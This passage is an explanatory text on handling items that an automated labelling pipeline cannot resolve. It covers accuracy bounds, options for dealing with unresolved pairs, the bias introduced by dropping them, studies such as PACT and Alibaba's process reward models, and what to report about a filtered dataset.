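The pipeline labelled 882,000 of the 900,000 resolved pairs correctly. If the other 100,000 all end up with wrong labels, accuracy over the whole million is 88.2%. If they all end up with right ones, it is 98.2%. In general, with coverage c and accuracy a on the resolved items, overall accuracy lies between

ca and ca + (1 − c).

The gap between these limits is 1 − c, the share of items left unresolved, so narrowing it requires checking a few unresolved pairs, not more resolved ones. People checked 1,000 pairs, including 100 unresolved ones, half of which had correct answers. If the developer labels every unresolved pair "correct", the 95% interval for the share of those labels that are right is 40–60%. Unresolved pairs make up a tenth of the corpus, so labelling them this way adds 4 to 6 points to the 88.2%.

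| Unresolved pairs checked | Answers found correct | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 88.2–98.2% |
| 24 | 12 | 91.1–95.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 92.2–94.2% |
| 400 | 200 | 92.7–93.7% |

These ranges are calculated as if the 98% were exact. When sampling error in both groups is included, the estimate from the original 1,000 checks is 93.2%, plus or minus 1.3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to scores on a filtered test set. Kamal and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the 6,302 texts they kept, and their figures imply that it chose the right category for about 75% of them. With the 2,152 excluded texts added back, its accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. Anyone who runs the model on ordinary GitHub discussions will meet texts like the excluded ones, and will need a rule for what counts as right before scoring them, such as accepting any of the concerns a text raises.

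### Comparing the options

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Costs nothing and adds no wrong labels | Shifts the data towards easy items |
| Send to people | Can settle hard items and show why the pipeline failed | Slow and expensive |
| Send to a stronger model | Cheap and fast | May repeat the pipeline's mistakes |
| Keep with a soft or multiple label | Preserves real ambiguity | Needs many judgments per item, and misleads if there is one right answer |
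| Assign a default label | Covers every item | Adds errors that follow a pattern |
| Release separately | Lets users decide | Takes extra work to document |

Having people label 100,000 unresolved pairs at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours and cost about $42,000 at $25 an hour. The real cost would probably be higher, because pairs the pipeline can't resolve tend to take people longer too.

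Yi kept the cost down on the French medical directories by having people review only the conflicts between models. A different reviewer resolved the conflicts within each of two pairs of models, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two resulting versions. On a test page with 380 fields, the versions had word error rates of 3.0% and 0.8% after the first round of review. The final review cut the error rate to 0.3%, although the final reviewer was also one of the first two.

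Reviewers who settle disagreements between two models should be free to reject both labels, because both may be wrong. One pair of models read the surname "Taibout" as "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". In *Peerify* (2026), a dataset of claims from reviews of scientific papers, a person settled every disagreement between two models and could enter a different label. One model was right in about 49% of the disagreements, the other in about 41%, and neither in the remaining tenth. Always accepting the better model's label would have been wrong for about half of the disputed claims.

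Suppose a stronger model resolves 60,000 of the 100,000 unresolved pairs and labels 90% of those correctly. Coverage rises from 90% to 96%, but the error rate among resolved pairs rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the developer's limit is 2%, the larger set exceeds it. The new labels also need their own audit.

**Soft labels.** A soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 for "correct". If a model is trained on a soft label q with the usual loss,

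−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

its best prediction is p = q, so it learns to be 70% sure. That is sensible when 70% of competent readers would accept the answer. If the answer is simply right or wrong and the 0.7 reflects the pipeline's own uncertainty, the model learns that uncertainty as though it were a fact about the question.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts soft labels for ambiguous test items but warns that they need many more human judgments. Estimating a 70–30 split to within ten points takes about 80 people per item, which is possible for a few hundred test items but not for 100,000 pairs.

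The developer could give every unresolved pair a default label. If that label is "correct", half of the default labels are wrong, and the error rate over the whole corpus becomes 6.8%. Among the pairs labelled "correct", the share with wrong answers rises from 1.2% to 6.7%. The new errors all fall on the kinds of question that are difficult for the pipeline, where a model is most likely to learn them. Labelling every unresolved pair "incorrect" is harmless if the developer trains only on pairs labelled "correct", because the effect is the same as dropping the unresolved pairs.

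According to their paper's appendix, Gundawar and colleagues kept a label in the main part of their benchmark only if every annotator agreed, and provided the disputed items as a separate "disagreement split". In the main text, however, a senior annotator settles disagreements, and items are discarded only if there is still no consensus. Users need to know which rule applied, because a unanimous label and a senior annotator's ruling are different kinds of evidence.

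The unanimity rule was also stricter for properties with three annotators than for those with two. If each person independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time, two people will both give it for 81% of items, and three will all give it for 73%. Items that pass with three annotators are therefore probably easier on average.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired the questions it could and released the unresolved ones separately. It checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, approving 668 without changes and correcting another 1,143. It couldn't establish whether the other 689 were valid, and published them as a documented group. Dropping every question that failed the first check would have left only 27% of the exam.

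For the million pairs, a reasonable plan is to rerun the failures, send what remains to a stronger model, and have people label a random sample of the pairs that are still unresolved. The developer can leave the other unresolved pairs out of training but should keep them in a separate file, with every model's label and, where known, the reason the pair could not be resolved.

### What dropping does to the data

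Suppose the developer wants to know how often the proposed answers are wrong. The true share is 15%, but among the resolved pairs it is 11.1%, because half of the unresolved pairs have wrong answers. The error from dropping items is

rate among kept items − true rate = share dropped × (rate among kept items − rate among dropped items).

Here that is 0.1 × (11.1 − 50), or −3.9 points. A larger corpus would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error, so dropping unresolved items is particularly risky in a study of rates.

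In a test set, it can change which model wins. Take 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unresolved and hard:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 resolved questions | 90% | 89% |
| 100 unresolved questions | 30% | 60% |
| All 1,000 questions | 84.0% | 86.1% |

Filtering unresolved items out of a test can put a weaker model ahead of one that is better overall. If the hard questions have answers, the developer should pay people to find them, since a test set is small enough for that. For ambiguous questions, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* suggests testing the same skill with multiple-choice questions in which one option is debatable and all the others are clearly wrong. A sound model should then pick the debatable option, so the label is not in dispute.

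Dropping unresolved items does less harm to some training sets, because they don't have to contain each kind of item in its natural proportion. A model can learn to convert units from 5,000 examples even if the pipeline dropped another 5,000, but it has much more trouble if the pipeline dropped nearly all the examples.

In *PACT*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question patients and make a diagnosis. AI models wrote four practice consultations for each hospital record. The researchers deleted all four if at least two failed to reach the recorded diagnosis, and kept all four if only one failed. This rule removed 957 of 6,128 records, and with them almost 1,600 consultations that had reached the recorded diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge a possible "easy-case bias" towards patients whose diagnosis is clearer.

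Li and colleagues tested the model on 438 other records that had not gone through this filter. With a simulated patient, it named the exact diagnosis in 55.3% of consultations, up from 32.5% before training. The filtered data were clearly useful, but the experiment can't show whether some of the 957 records would have helped more. If the test records had been filtered the same way, the score would probably have been higher without the model being any better.

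Dropping hard items does more harm in reinforcement learning, because many of the remaining questions may be ones the model always answers correctly, and it learns nothing from those.

### Keeping only what two methods agree on

A team at Alibaba tested a much more aggressive filter. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models that score each step of a maths solution instead of just its final answer. They had two ways to label a step:

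- **Sampling:** a model finished the solution eight times from that step. The step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right final answer.
- **Judging:** a large language model read the solution and marked each step.

Sampling is often wrong about where an error is, because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if sampling and the second method agreed on the error's location. They kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions, and half when they repeated the procedure with 3 million.

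They then trained a model on each set of labels and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

| Training labels | Solutions, approximately | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Only where both agreed | 344,000 | Similar to the judge model |
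| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Dropping 60% of the data produced a much better model than sampling alone. The model was not clearly better than one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, but it took less time to train. Dropping the data saved no labelling, because the team had to run both methods on everything. In a different test, the models picked the best of eight answers, and the three automated sets gave almost the same results.

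A later model of the same size, also trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

The filter probably removed a larger share of hard problems than easy ones. The model trained on sampled labels accepted 91% of sound solutions to school-level problems but only 54% of those to a set of olympiad-level problems. For the model trained on the judge's labels, the figures were 99% and 95%. If the labels differ in the same way, the two methods agree less often on hard problems, so the filter removes more of them. The test set hadn't gone through this filter, so easier test questions don't explain the good results.

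The experiments are also evidence against using soft labels for questions with a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues tried soft labels equal to the share of the eight attempts that succeeded. Before filtering, these worked about as well as yes-or-no labels, but after filtering, the yes-or-no labels did much better. Their explanation is that a step is either right or wrong, so giving a correct step 0.6 because the model often failed later makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart.

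### Does dropping disagreement remove minority views?

Munir and colleagues, who also object to majority votes, argue that agreement statistics encourage researchers to discard disagreement, because the simplest way to raise the score is to remove the annotators or labels that differ.

In one study, changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of its verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Another study reported that 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping small categories before the analysis. Automatic quality filters for images have also removed LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than others.

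Munir and colleagues favour methods that preserve the range of annotators' opinions or have annotators explain their reasons to each other. Disagreement about what counts as hate speech can reach 71% in conflict zones, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can reveal the context behind it.

The argument is strong for questions about offence, safety or taste, but much weaker when a question has one right answer. If three people say that 17 × 24 is 408 and a fourth says 398, keeping both answers preserves a mistake. Munir and colleagues themselves say that majority voting silences minorities particularly in subjective tasks. But a majority vote doesn't settle hard factual questions either, because a lone dissenter can be right, especially if that person is the only specialist.

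Filtering can also remove minorities' questions from factual data. A question about Nigerian land law has an answer, but models have probably seen little text on the subject and may disagree about it. If 2% of the pairs concern topics like this and the pipeline resolves only half of them, dropping the unresolved pairs reduces their share to 1.1%, even if every remaining label is right. The developer should therefore compare the mix of topics, languages and regions before and after filtering, even in data where each question clearly has one answer.

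### What to report about a filtered dataset

Users of a filtered dataset need to know how many items there were before and after each step, and why any were removed. GitReq's four reasons fit in one sentence, yet they show that allowing several labels per text would have kept a third of the excluded texts.

Comparing the counts for each class before and after annotation shows whether the mix has shifted. Of the GitReq texts that entered annotation, 620 were candidates for the "functional" category, which covers what software should do, and the final set has 531 functional texts. The other categories together fell from 7,934 to 5,771. If few texts changed category along the way, functional texts were about half as likely to be lost as the others.

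Difficulty needs a measure that doesn't depend on the filter, such as the share of questions that a fixed outside model gets wrong. For the running example, the comparison could look like this, with invented figures for the outside model:

| | All pairs | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Incorrect answers, from the audit | 15% | 11.1% | 50% |
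| Questions that an outside model gets wrong | 22% | 18% | 58% |
| Label accuracy, with "correct" as the default | 93.2% | 98% | 50% |

The developer should also report the main results with and without the dropped items. In a study of rates, the developer should give the estimate from the kept items alongside one that includes a weighted sample of the dropped items. For a trained model, the developer should test it on a few hundred human-labelled dropped items and publish that score alongside the score on the kept items.
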